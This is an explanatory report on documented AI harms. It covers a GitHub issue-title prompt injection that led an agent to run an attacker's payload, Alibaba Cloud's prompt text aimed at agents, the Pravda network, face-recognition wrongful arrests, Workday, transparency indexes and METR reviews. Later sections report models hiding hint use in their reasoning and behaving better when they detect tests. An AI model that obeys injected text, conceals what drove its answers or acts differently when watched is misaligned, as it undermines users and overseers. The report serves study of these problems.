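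The evidence that Claude followed the attacker's instructions is indirect but strong. Claude Opus 4.5 had run the payload in all of Khan's tests, and the attacker's issue title used almost the same words. Three days after the issue appeared, Cline's nightly builds began failing in a way typical of a tool Khan had published for tampering with shared storage. On 10 February, someone wrote to Khan claiming to have working credentials.

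LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected, because automated systems download packages too. Those affected got a program they had not asked for, but Cline found no sign that anyone had taken their data. The same access could have done far more harm. Khan points out that Cline had celebrated five million installations, and a hostile attacker could have sent malware through an official update. Cline now says that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands.

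### Alibaba Cloud

In the most recent case, in early December 2026, Alibaba Cloud's own servers sent a long block of English text to an AI agent that a developer in China was using with the company's official command-line tool. The agent received the text instead of a normal answer when ordinary requests began to fail. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the text contained a request for the user's login name, email address and internet address, as well as the agent's task and its instructions.

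Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text. It said a high rate of requests had triggered a defence against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop returning such messages as prompts. This doesn't fully explain what happened, because the developer later got the same text in response to a single request, although the account might have been flagged for the earlier heavy use.

Nobody had breached the software, and there is no sign that any agent handed over the data, though Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any. Like most of the site owners in the web search, the company was trying to control machines that used its service. But it asked for customers' personal details, which are more sensitive than the random numbers a small website's owner might request from a scraper. An agent also has more reason to trust its cloud provider than a stranger's web page.

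### Hidden messages to reviewers

Some people only want an AI to say something flattering. Unit 42 found instructions on a Costa Rican spa's website for models to write only positive reviews. Scientists have tried the same thing. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that it had found hidden prompts in 17 unpublished papers by authors from 14 institutions. The authors used white text or tiny letters to ask for a positive review, in case a reviewer gave the paper to a chatbot instead of reading it.

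One author defended the prompts as a trap for lazy reviewers. That defense would be more convincing if they had included only a request that would expose the reviewer, such as using an odd word, as many website owners do. A request for praise also benefits the author. It is unclear whether any of the prompts worked, because finding out would require knowing which reviewers used a chatbot and what they would have written without it.

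### The Pravda network

Propagandists can influence a chatbot without giving it instructions, by publishing so much material that it finds their version of events. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that the material is meant mainly for software.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells its data to AI developers, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard presented this as evidence that the network was succeeding at "LLM grooming", some people's term for deliberately feeding propaganda to language models.

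Maxim Alyukov and colleagues replied later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. In their test of four chatbots, only 5% of answers repeated false claims and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. They argued that this happened mostly because other sources were scarce. If a rumour about a small town appears on 30 Pravda sites and no newspaper has denied it, a chatbot that searches the web will find only the rumour.

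Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network was pushing, and in some questions it treated the claim as true or asked for help spreading it. That is a reasonable way to look for weak points, but it doesn't show what an ordinary user would typically see.

Results from Zscaler on a different subject fit the idea that missing sources matter. The company asked 26 models to identify trustworthy websites for DeBank, a cryptocurrency service. One candidate was a fake site with hidden text claiming that it was the official one. None of the models trusted the fake when they also saw the real site. GPT-5.4 trusted it when shown other sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when shown only the fake. These are single failures, so they are weak evidence of which model is safer.

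The Pravda network's operators may intend to fill gaps in reliable coverage, so a shortage of sources doesn't clear them of blame. But the shortage does affect the remedy. If propaganda had changed what the models learned in training, developers would have to clean their data and train again. If chatbots repeat it mainly because a search turns up nothing better, developers could have them warn users when all the sources for a claim belong to one network, and a single reliable article might be enough to correct the answer.

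## Harm recorded by courts and public inquiries

People may never notice that an AI agent has paid $3 of their money to a scammer, but they notice when the police put them in jail. If they sue, their lawyers can demand emails and case notes and question officers under oath. Parliamentary committees and regulators have similar powers. The records of these lawsuits and inquiries are often the only public account of a failure that includes the victim's name, the date of each decision and the official who made it.

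Court and inquiry records differ in how much they prove. A complaint, which starts a lawsuit, contains one side's allegations. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss the case early, the judge assumes the allegations are true and considers only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Inquiries usually hear from both sides before reaching findings.

These records can't show how common a failure is. Many wrongly accused people don't know that software was involved or can't afford a lawyer, and there is no national count of face searches by American police.

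### Arrests after a false match

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home in front of his family. According to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), software had flagged his driver's licence photo as a likely match for a man who stole designer watches from a shop in 2018. Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, recounts that officers held Williams overnight before showing him two images from the shop's security footage, and that he told them he was not the man pictured.

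His arrest became public that June and is still the best-known case. *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed on behalf of Robert Dillon, a Florida man, lists two earlier arrests, both from 2019. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks, who spent ten days in jail although he had been miles from the crime. Detroit police held Michael Oliver for three days. In 2023, Detroit police also arrested Porcha Woodruff after a false match and a photo lineup. Detroit now forbids arrests based only on a match followed by a lineup.

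In several later cases the suspect lived in another state. Georgia police arrested Randal Quran Reid in 2022 on a warrant from Louisiana, where he had never been. Jalil Richardson, who lived in North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail after a false match in Jacksonville, Florida, before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. When a suspect lives far away, an officer should check whether the person was in the area.

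Police sometimes receive face recognition matches from outside their department. After someone impersonated a SunTrust bank customer in December 2019, an alert service used face recognition to suggest Kimberlee Williams as the suspect. The bank's investigator compared her arrest photos with pictures from the bank. ACLU (2026) quotes the investigator's memo to a Maryland detective. Police arrested Williams in June 2021. A department's rules about its officers' use of face recognition may not cover a match sent by a bank.

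According to the ACLU complaint, there were 15 known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States as of July 2026. In September, Payne (2026) reported another in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, bringing the total to at least 16. Jacksonville deputies had handcuffed a supermarket's assistant manager in front of customers and accused him of trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online.

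### From a photo of a screen to a night in jail

Dillon's complaint describes one of these arrests in unusual detail:

1. On 2 November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The restaurant's manager later told police that he was a regular customer.
2. The next day, an officer used a phone to photograph a screen that was showing the security footage. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.
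3. Scott O'Connell, the lead investigator, sent pictures of the man to nearby agencies. Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through a face recognition program and replied on 15 December. O'Connell's notes record "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.
4. O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon denied involvement, explained that he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell left the call out of the case file.
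5. On 10 January 2024, another officer showed the manager six photographs, one of them of Dillon. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. Police never showed the photographs to the girl.
6. Two days later, a search of licence plate readers found no record of Dillon's two vehicles in the county on the day of the crime or the days on either side of it.
7. On 31 July, after six months with no entries in the file, O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant. He included the 93% match and the manager's choice, but not the phone call, the plate search or the manager's remark about a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant the next day.
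8. A deputy arrested Dillon at home in August. He spent a night in jail, and had to borrow money and pledge the title to his truck to get out.

The software's one error in this sequence was to rate Dillon's face as very similar to a stranger's. Searches of a large database can be expected to produce such errors. The sheriff's office had access to FACES, a Florida system with more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Suppose a database covers 38 million innocent people, and one in a million of them looks enough like the culprit to score 93% or more. Then 38 innocent people would score that high. Even if the culprit is also in the database and scores that high, each match has only a 1 in 39 chance, or about 2.6%, of being the right person.

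The officers treated the score as if it were the probability that Dillon was guilty. The score measures how similar two faces are on the program's own scale, which a reader couldn't tell from "93% match" in an email. The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs FACES, told ABC News that its results "are never 'matches'" and that liability rested solely with any officer who made an arrest on that basis (*Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology*, 2026). The amended complaint no longer names that office as a defendant.

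The photo lineup largely repeated the software's match rather than providing separate evidence. The software had matched Dillon to the footage because he resembled the man in it, and police then filled the lineup with five photographs of people who resembled Dillon. A witness who compared all six with her memory of the real man would naturally find Dillon's the closest. According to the complaint, witnesses picked the wrong person from a lineup in more than half of the 15 known cases.

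The officers had several chances to discover the mistake. A regular customer would probably appear in older footage, which might have shown the man's face more clearly, and an order through the restaurant's app might have led to a name. The plate search is weaker evidence, since a car can easily travel without passing a plate reader, but the judge should have been told about it. Jacksonville Beach police already had a written rule that face recognition results are "strictly investigative leads", but it did not specify what officers should check before asking for a warrant.

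This is Dillon's account, and no court has ruled on it. The strongest parts quote the officers' own notes, the warrant application and the manager's handwritten statement. Other parts are the lawyers' inferences, including the claim that Walters searched with the photographs of the screen rather than better images. The Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville sheriff told ABC News that they could not comment. Prosecutors dropped the case weeks after the arrest, but it took Dillon nearly a year to get the arrest off his record.

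### How long Angela Lipps was in jail

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, was the victim of a similar mistake but spent far longer in custody. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) and Lipps's own complaint both say six months, while other news reports give 108 days.

The Fargo police timeline in Coen (2026), *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*, explains the difference. Officers arrested Lipps in Tennessee on 14 July 2025. She entered a North Dakota jail 108 days later, on 30 October, and left it after another 54 days, on 23 December. The total is 162 days, or a little over five months. Lipps's complaint puts her release on 24 December, which would make the total 163.

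The false match was not the only cause of her long detention. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), citing the complaint, reports that Tennessee held her for several months while it dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated earlier case. But she was jailed because of the Fargo warrant, and in North Dakota she could not pay the $100,000 bond. Fargo's police chief said his department did not know she was in custody until 5 December, more than five weeks after she arrived. A week later, her lawyer told prosecutors that there was evidence in her favour, and she was released 11 days after that.

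An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo had run the search. The picture came from a fake identity card that a woman had used at several banks, and the software matched it to a photo of Lipps on social media. A forger can put anyone's photo on a card, so even a perfect match would not have shown who used it. Lipps alleges that the Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, did not tell the judge where the picture had come from. She also alleges that she differed from the woman in the bank footage in build, facial features and tattoos.

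Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, defended the arrest by pointing out that a prosecutor had reviewed the investigation and a judge had approved the warrant and authorised extradition. But each reviewer saw only what the previous one had passed on, so this defence is weaker if, as Lipps alleges, Heck left out facts that would have made them hesitate. Bank records eventually showed that Lipps was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. By then she had lost her home, her car and, according to TechSpot, her dog. She is asking for $10 million.

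### A match alone is not enough

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled on how much evidence an arrest needs. Police in the city of Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, alleging that Kilmer had relied on face recognition alone.

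ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Judge S. Chad Meredith refused on 6 November to dismiss the case. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Kilmer had claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Meredith denied him immunity at this stage and found "good reason" to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

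Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and Osorio still has to prove his allegations. The ruling comes from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it. Its effect will depend largely on what counts as corroboration. Police in Dillon's case had a match and a confident witness, so they could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to them. Dillon would reply that the lineup added almost nothing to the match. Detroit and Indiana have settled this question in their own rules, which require evidence beyond a match and a lineup identification.

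### What the cases show about race

The first six people whose arrests became public were all Black. This fits the controlled tests, in which many programs returned false matches more often for Black people. But six cases can't show how much of the pattern came from the software. Three of the six arrests were in Detroit, where more than three-quarters of residents are Black. If 80% of the searches behind such arrests had been for Black suspects, and the software had been equally accurate for everyone, there would still have been about a 26% chance (0.8⁶) that all six were Black.

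Later cases are more varied. For example, police were looking for a white man when they arrested Dillon. His case doesn't refute the concern about race, since a program can produce false matches for every group and still produce more for one of them. To measure that difference, a researcher would need the number of searches for each group and the number of innocent people those searches returned, and lawsuits don't provide either number.

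A difference in the software's accuracy between groups could also grow or shrink after a match is made. If officers checked alibis more carefully for some suspects than for others, arrests would be unequal even if the matches were equally accurate. The known cases are good evidence that false matches lead to the arrest of innocent people and that Black people were prominent among the early victims, but they don't reliably show how large any racial gap is.

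### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of many parents' childcare costs in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to the money. For more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of these parents as fraudsters. It often demanded back everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing document or a small unpaid bill. Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes.

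From 2013 the authority used a risk model to help choose which claims its staff should check. The model learned from earlier claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It scored each new claim, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials got no explanation of why a claim had scored highly, so they did not know what to check.

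Until 2018, one input to the Dutch tax authority's model was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The country's data protection authority concluded in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority needed to know only whether applicants were living in the country legally, as many foreigners are. The regulator also found that in May 2018 the tax authority still held records of the second nationality of 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted in 2014. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021.

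Officials also discriminated without using the model. When they suspected some Ghanaian nationals of fraud, they pulled the records of every Ghanaian applicant. In 2014 a team of fraud investigators decided, without relying on a risk score, to stop payments to about 300 families because it suspected their childminding agency. An official commission later found that the authority had been biased against these parents from the start.

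The law made the consequences of a mistake far worse. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the government pays €10,000. The parents can prove that they paid the provider €11,500, so €500, or one twenty-fourth of the cost, is missing. A proportionate rule would reclaim one twenty-fourth of the benefit, about €417. But the tax authority read the law as giving parents no right to any benefit unless they had paid the full cost, so the family would owe €10,000, or 24 times as much. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

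A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed the tax authority, the ministers who wanted tough action on fraud, the courts that upheld the results, and parliament itself, which had passed a law with no exceptions for hardship. The government resigned in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in 2024, reached similar conclusions about the wider campaign against benefit fraud and warned that the same thing could happen again.

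Early official estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. By 2025, roughly 69,000 had applied for compensation, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. These totals count everyone whom the authority treated unfairly in the ways the compensation scheme covers, whether or not the algorithm harmed them, although the scandal is often described as harm caused by the algorithm.

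Neither the regulator nor the committee worked out how many of the victims the model had selected. The model probably affected who came under suspicion more than what happened to them next. The tax authority's demands would still have ruined families, though perhaps different ones, if it had removed nationality from the model and changed nothing else. If it had kept the biased model but reclaimed only the €417, foreign parents would have faced more checks and more small bills, which would have been unfair but rarely ruinous.

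The model was still partly to blame. It let officials apply a harsh rule to far more people than they could have picked out by hand, and it made their suspicions seem objective. In the earlier formula for total harm, the law accounted for most of L, the loss from each error, while the model affected the number of errors and who suffered them.

### Mobley v. Workday

The American lawsuit against Workday could become the most important court test of hiring software, but so far it has produced little evidence of what the software does. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, was rejected for more than 100 jobs after applying through Workday's platform. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that the rejection was automated, but it does not show why he was rejected.

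Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's screening tools disproportionately reject applicants who are Black, disabled or over 40. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed most of the disparate impact claims, which don't depend on intent, to proceed. Private lawsuits of this kind have become more important since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact when they enforce civil rights laws.

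In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claims to go forward as a collective action, which other people in the same position can choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the requirement for this step as a low bar. Mobley had to make a plausible case that the applicants shared something important, and Lin found that they did because Workday used AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" them. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep the applicants from hearing about the case. After both sides have exchanged evidence, Workday can still try to show that the applicants' situations are too different for a collective action.

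The judge made three more important rulings in the summer of 2026, which Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists by date:

| Date | Ruling | Whom it helped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Workday can keep its bias-testing data confidential | Workday |
| 22 June | Claims under California law can continue | Mostly the applicants |
| 6 July | Workday can't appeal immediately on the age claims | The applicants |

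On 1 June, Lin held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and their clients confidential, protected the data from Workday's bias tests of its own tools. The results might have come close to answering the main question in the case. The ruling doesn't imply that they were bad, and companies may test more honestly if they know that the results can't be used against them. But it also lets a company learn whether its product discriminates and withhold the answer from the people it rejected. The plaintiffs will have to analyze applicants' records themselves, which is slower and depends on getting those records.

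Judge Lin let applicants who lived outside California and applied for jobs elsewhere bring claims against Workday under California law. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, from Duane Morris, a law firm that defends employers, attributes this to the applicants' allegation that Workday designed, trained and ran the tools at its California headquarters, so the scores and rejections came from there. Lin also rejected Workday's argument that it could not be liable if the employer using its tools was not, because California law can hold a company directly responsible when it carries out hiring tasks for an employer. If that view prevails, vendors as well as their customers could be liable for discrimination.

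Lin also let one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, argue that the tools can infer disability from signs such as a gap in employment. But Lin dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian American applicants and struck out allegations about how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either.

The July ruling leaves open a question that could still end much of the case. Workday argues that the federal age discrimination law lets only employees, not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have read the law that way in other cases. Lin disagreed, and she refused Workday's request to have the appeals court for California decide the point immediately because an appeal in the middle of the case would not move it forward. Workday can raise the issue again after a final judgment.

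No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do, saying that they compare applicants' qualifications with what the employer asked for, do not use protected characteristics, and leave hiring decisions to its customers. The matched résumé experiments make bias in such tools plausible, and a single vendor could repeat the same error across many employers, but neither point shows that Mobley was discriminated against. Three years of litigation have mostly settled who can sue and under which laws. The plaintiffs' side has contributed to the delay, and in January 2026 Lin criticised their lawyers over evidence that they had been "asleep at the wheel".

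### What incident databases count

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI in public databases. The best known is the AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors group reports of the same event into a single incident. A company planning to use face recognition could learn a lot from reading about earlier failures. The databases are useful for finding such cases, but their totals are much harder to interpret.

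An incident can be almost any size. One entry contains The Telegraph's *Facial recognition cameras ‘more likely to wrongly flag black and Asian people’* (2025), which reports on the National Physical Laboratory's test of British police software. The test found a serious problem but identified no one whom the software had harmed. The Dutch benefits scandal also counts as one incident, so the number of incidents doesn't measure how many people were harmed or how badly.

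The totals also depend on how much of the harm gets reported. If AI systems seriously harm 1,000 people a year and journalists report 2% of the cases, the database gains 20 incidents. If a few more newspapers cover the subject and the share rises to 6%, it gains 60, even though the harm hasn't changed. The total can also fall when an agency stops telling people that software influenced a decision, even if the agency makes as many mistakes as before.

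Reporting delays also distort the trend. The ACLU complaint gives the months of arrest and first public report for 12 of the wrongful arrests, and the median delay was about nine and a half months. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis took more than three years to become public, and Kimberlee Williams's took nearly five. A chart by publication date would count her 2021 arrest in 2026, while a chart by arrest date would make recent years look safer than they were because some arrests from those years haven't become public yet.

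An agency that records every use of its facial recognition system can report how often the system makes mistakes. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from 3.1 million images, or about one in 300,000, according to The Telegraph. Officers dismissed four of the alerts and spoke to the other six people for less than five minutes each. Eight of the ten people were Black or from other ethnic minorities. Readers could judge whether the system was biased against these groups only if the police also published how many of the 3.1 million images showed people from each group.

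## Evidence that systems and their makers are opaque

The Metropolitan Police counted its false alerts but did not publish how many people from each group its cameras had scanned. Much of the evidence of opacity consists of similar gaps, where someone could have given a figure and didn't. Unlike a wrongful arrest, which leaves a warrant and a jail record, missing information leaves no record unless someone asks for it and writes down the reply.

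Researchers study opacity in two ways. One is to ask many organisations the same questions and record which ones answer. The other, used when a system comes with an explanation, is to check whether the explanation matches what produced the result.

As described earlier, the Home Office would not tell reporters which match threshold police were using, and a judge let Workday keep its bias tests confidential. Each case is solid evidence about one organisation, but it can't show how typical that organisation is. An organisation that doesn't provide a figure may be withholding it or, as in Rotterdam, may never have calculated it. A disclosure rule would help only in the first case, because in the second someone must first make the organisation calculate the figure.

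### What companies publish about their models

The broadest survey of this kind covers the makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build chatbots and other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a question with a written standard for what counts as an answer, and a company gets a point for each standard it meets. Of the questions, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and energy; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and who tested them; and 36 cover its use after release, such as how often the company enforces its rules and whether it reports misuse.

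Seven companies wrote their own reports for the Index. The researchers looked up the answers for the other six, with help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

The average score was 40.69. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Seven of the best-known developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, averaged 36. IBM's ability to answer nearly everything suggests that the low scores are mostly a choice.

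| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' own reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies' reports, researchers' own search for six |

The scores in the table are hard to compare across years. Scores rose in 2024 partly because companies used their reports to release information they had not published before, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several stricter. They also added four companies, all of which scored below the average. The published figures imply an average of about 49 without those four, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the apparent fall.

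Better evidence of decline is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, which is probably too large a drop for stricter scoring to explain.

Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models. They publish many test results, but outsiders often can't reproduce them, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Suppose a model has seen 300 of the 1,000 questions in a test, with answers, and can solve 60% of the rest. It will score 300 + 0.6 × 700 = 720, or 72%, and a reader who doesn't know about the overlap will considerably overestimate its ability.

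Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing Without Knowing*, first published in 2016, that being able to look inside a system doesn't mean understanding it or having any power over it. This criticism also applies to the Index, which awards a point for publishing something whether or not anybody can use it. In Burrell's terms, it measures secrecy but not complexity or lack of expertise. It also covers developers rather than the banks and agencies that use their models. If a lender built its screening software on an IBM model, a rejected applicant couldn't learn the reason for the rejection from IBM's 95 points.

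### What an inspector may see and publish

Some information may be too sensitive to publish but safe to show an inspector. AI developers have begun to share such information with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR's reviews are unusual evidence about opacity because the reviewers can compare the public version of a company's argument with the material behind it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions, was low as of July. It argues, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have any serious undetected misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026)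 and agreed that the risk was probably low. But they thought so mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these lowered their opinion of its monitoring below what the published evidence alone would have supported. A careful outside reader would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, with no way to find out. The reviewers themselves saw only the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or cut any part of it, though it did neither.

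Outside reviewers can also catch plain mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that models would automate research and development, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence had since appeared, including METR's own tests.

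Anthropic has since given METR much more access, and six METR staff now have access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require the six to remove certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out, however, that the company has given up its veto.

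METR's greater access has not so far given the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

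The missing evidence matters because, by METR's own account, much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment, even though experts with the full data could disagree.

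Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued against this kind of arrangement in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that companies' safety claims are currently too vague to verify, so investigators should focus on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outsiders could then judge the evaluators too, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepts that redactions will prevent complete openness. Even METR's investigation of an earlier incident, which Cotra considers a good example, left out the prompts the team used.

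### Whether a model's reasoning matches its answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Companies have come to rely on chains of thought for oversight. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one model monitors another by reading its reasoning and actions.

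In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models give faithful accounts of their reasoning. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Others were suspect, such as a note giving the answer and saying it came from unauthorised access to a system. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention the hint.

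A model sometimes changes its answer between attempts even without a hint, so the researchers corrected for chance. Suppose that, on a set of four-option questions, a model switches to the hinted option 40 times and to each of the two remaining options four times. About four of the 40 switches were probably accidental, and the hint explains the other 36. If the reasoning mentions the hint in nine cases, the score is 9 ÷ 36 = 25%.

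Claude scored 25% and R1 scored 39%. Claude mentioned the hint about unauthorised access 41% of the time, while R1 mentioned it only 19% of the time. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Chen and colleagues trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The model learned to take the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings, its reasoning mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

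Given these results, a model's failure to mention a hint is only weak evidence that it didn't use the hint. Suppose a model uses a hint half the time, mentions it in a quarter of those cases, and never mentions a hint it didn't use. If its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the chance that the model used it falls only from 50% to 43% (0.375 ÷ 0.875), whereas a mention raises that chance to 100%.

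Planted hints are artificial, but researchers have found unfaithful reasoning without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used pairs of contradictory questions, such as whether one river is longer than a second and whether the second is longer than the first. A model would sometimes say yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini showed this kind of contradiction on 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on only 0.04% when it reasoned at length first. Ordinary questions may therefore produce much less unfaithfulness than the hint tests do, at least in models trained to reason.

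The hints were also very easy to use. A model can copy "the answer is A" without any intermediate steps, so its reasoning can omit the hint and still look complete. Later in 2025, Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues at METR tested clues that a model could use only by working through several steps, and the written reasoning nearly always showed that work. If that holds generally, reading a model's reasoning is a decent way to catch a complicated plan but a poor way to catch bias. A slight preference for one applicant's name requires no such steps, which may be why the reasoning in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests showed no sign of the bias.

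By 2026 researchers had mostly stopped looking for a single faithfulness score per model. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure. It also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can tell from the text what the model is doing. Reasoning can be accurate and still omit the factor that a monitor needs to know about. Scores also depend on the judge, who has to decide whether a passing remark about the professor counts as admitting that the model used the hint.

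The most recent evidence comes from AISI, which reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening in the models it tests before release. The 25% and 39% figures are for older models and aren't current, but there is no good basis for assuming that newer models have fixed the problem.

### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability research examines a model's internal calculations instead of relying on the model's own account. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something a person can name, and trace how they influence one another. They then suppress or replace a feature to see whether the answer changes as expected. This test makes their findings stronger evidence than an explanation that merely sounds right.

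Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then for Austin. It answered Sacramento when the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California.

The researchers also found that the model gave a false account of how it did arithmetic. It added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. The model had presumably learned that description from text written by people, separately from its own way of adding, so the false account can be explained without an intent to deceive.

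This method gave the researchers a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured just part of the calculation. A prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse, while an agent may work through hundreds of pages in a single task.

Developers have since used similar tools in safety checks. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found features in the model linked to detecting that it was being tested. Suppressing some of them made the model misbehave somewhat more often. This suggested that its good behaviour in tests depended partly on detecting that they were tests, which its behaviour alone would not have revealed.

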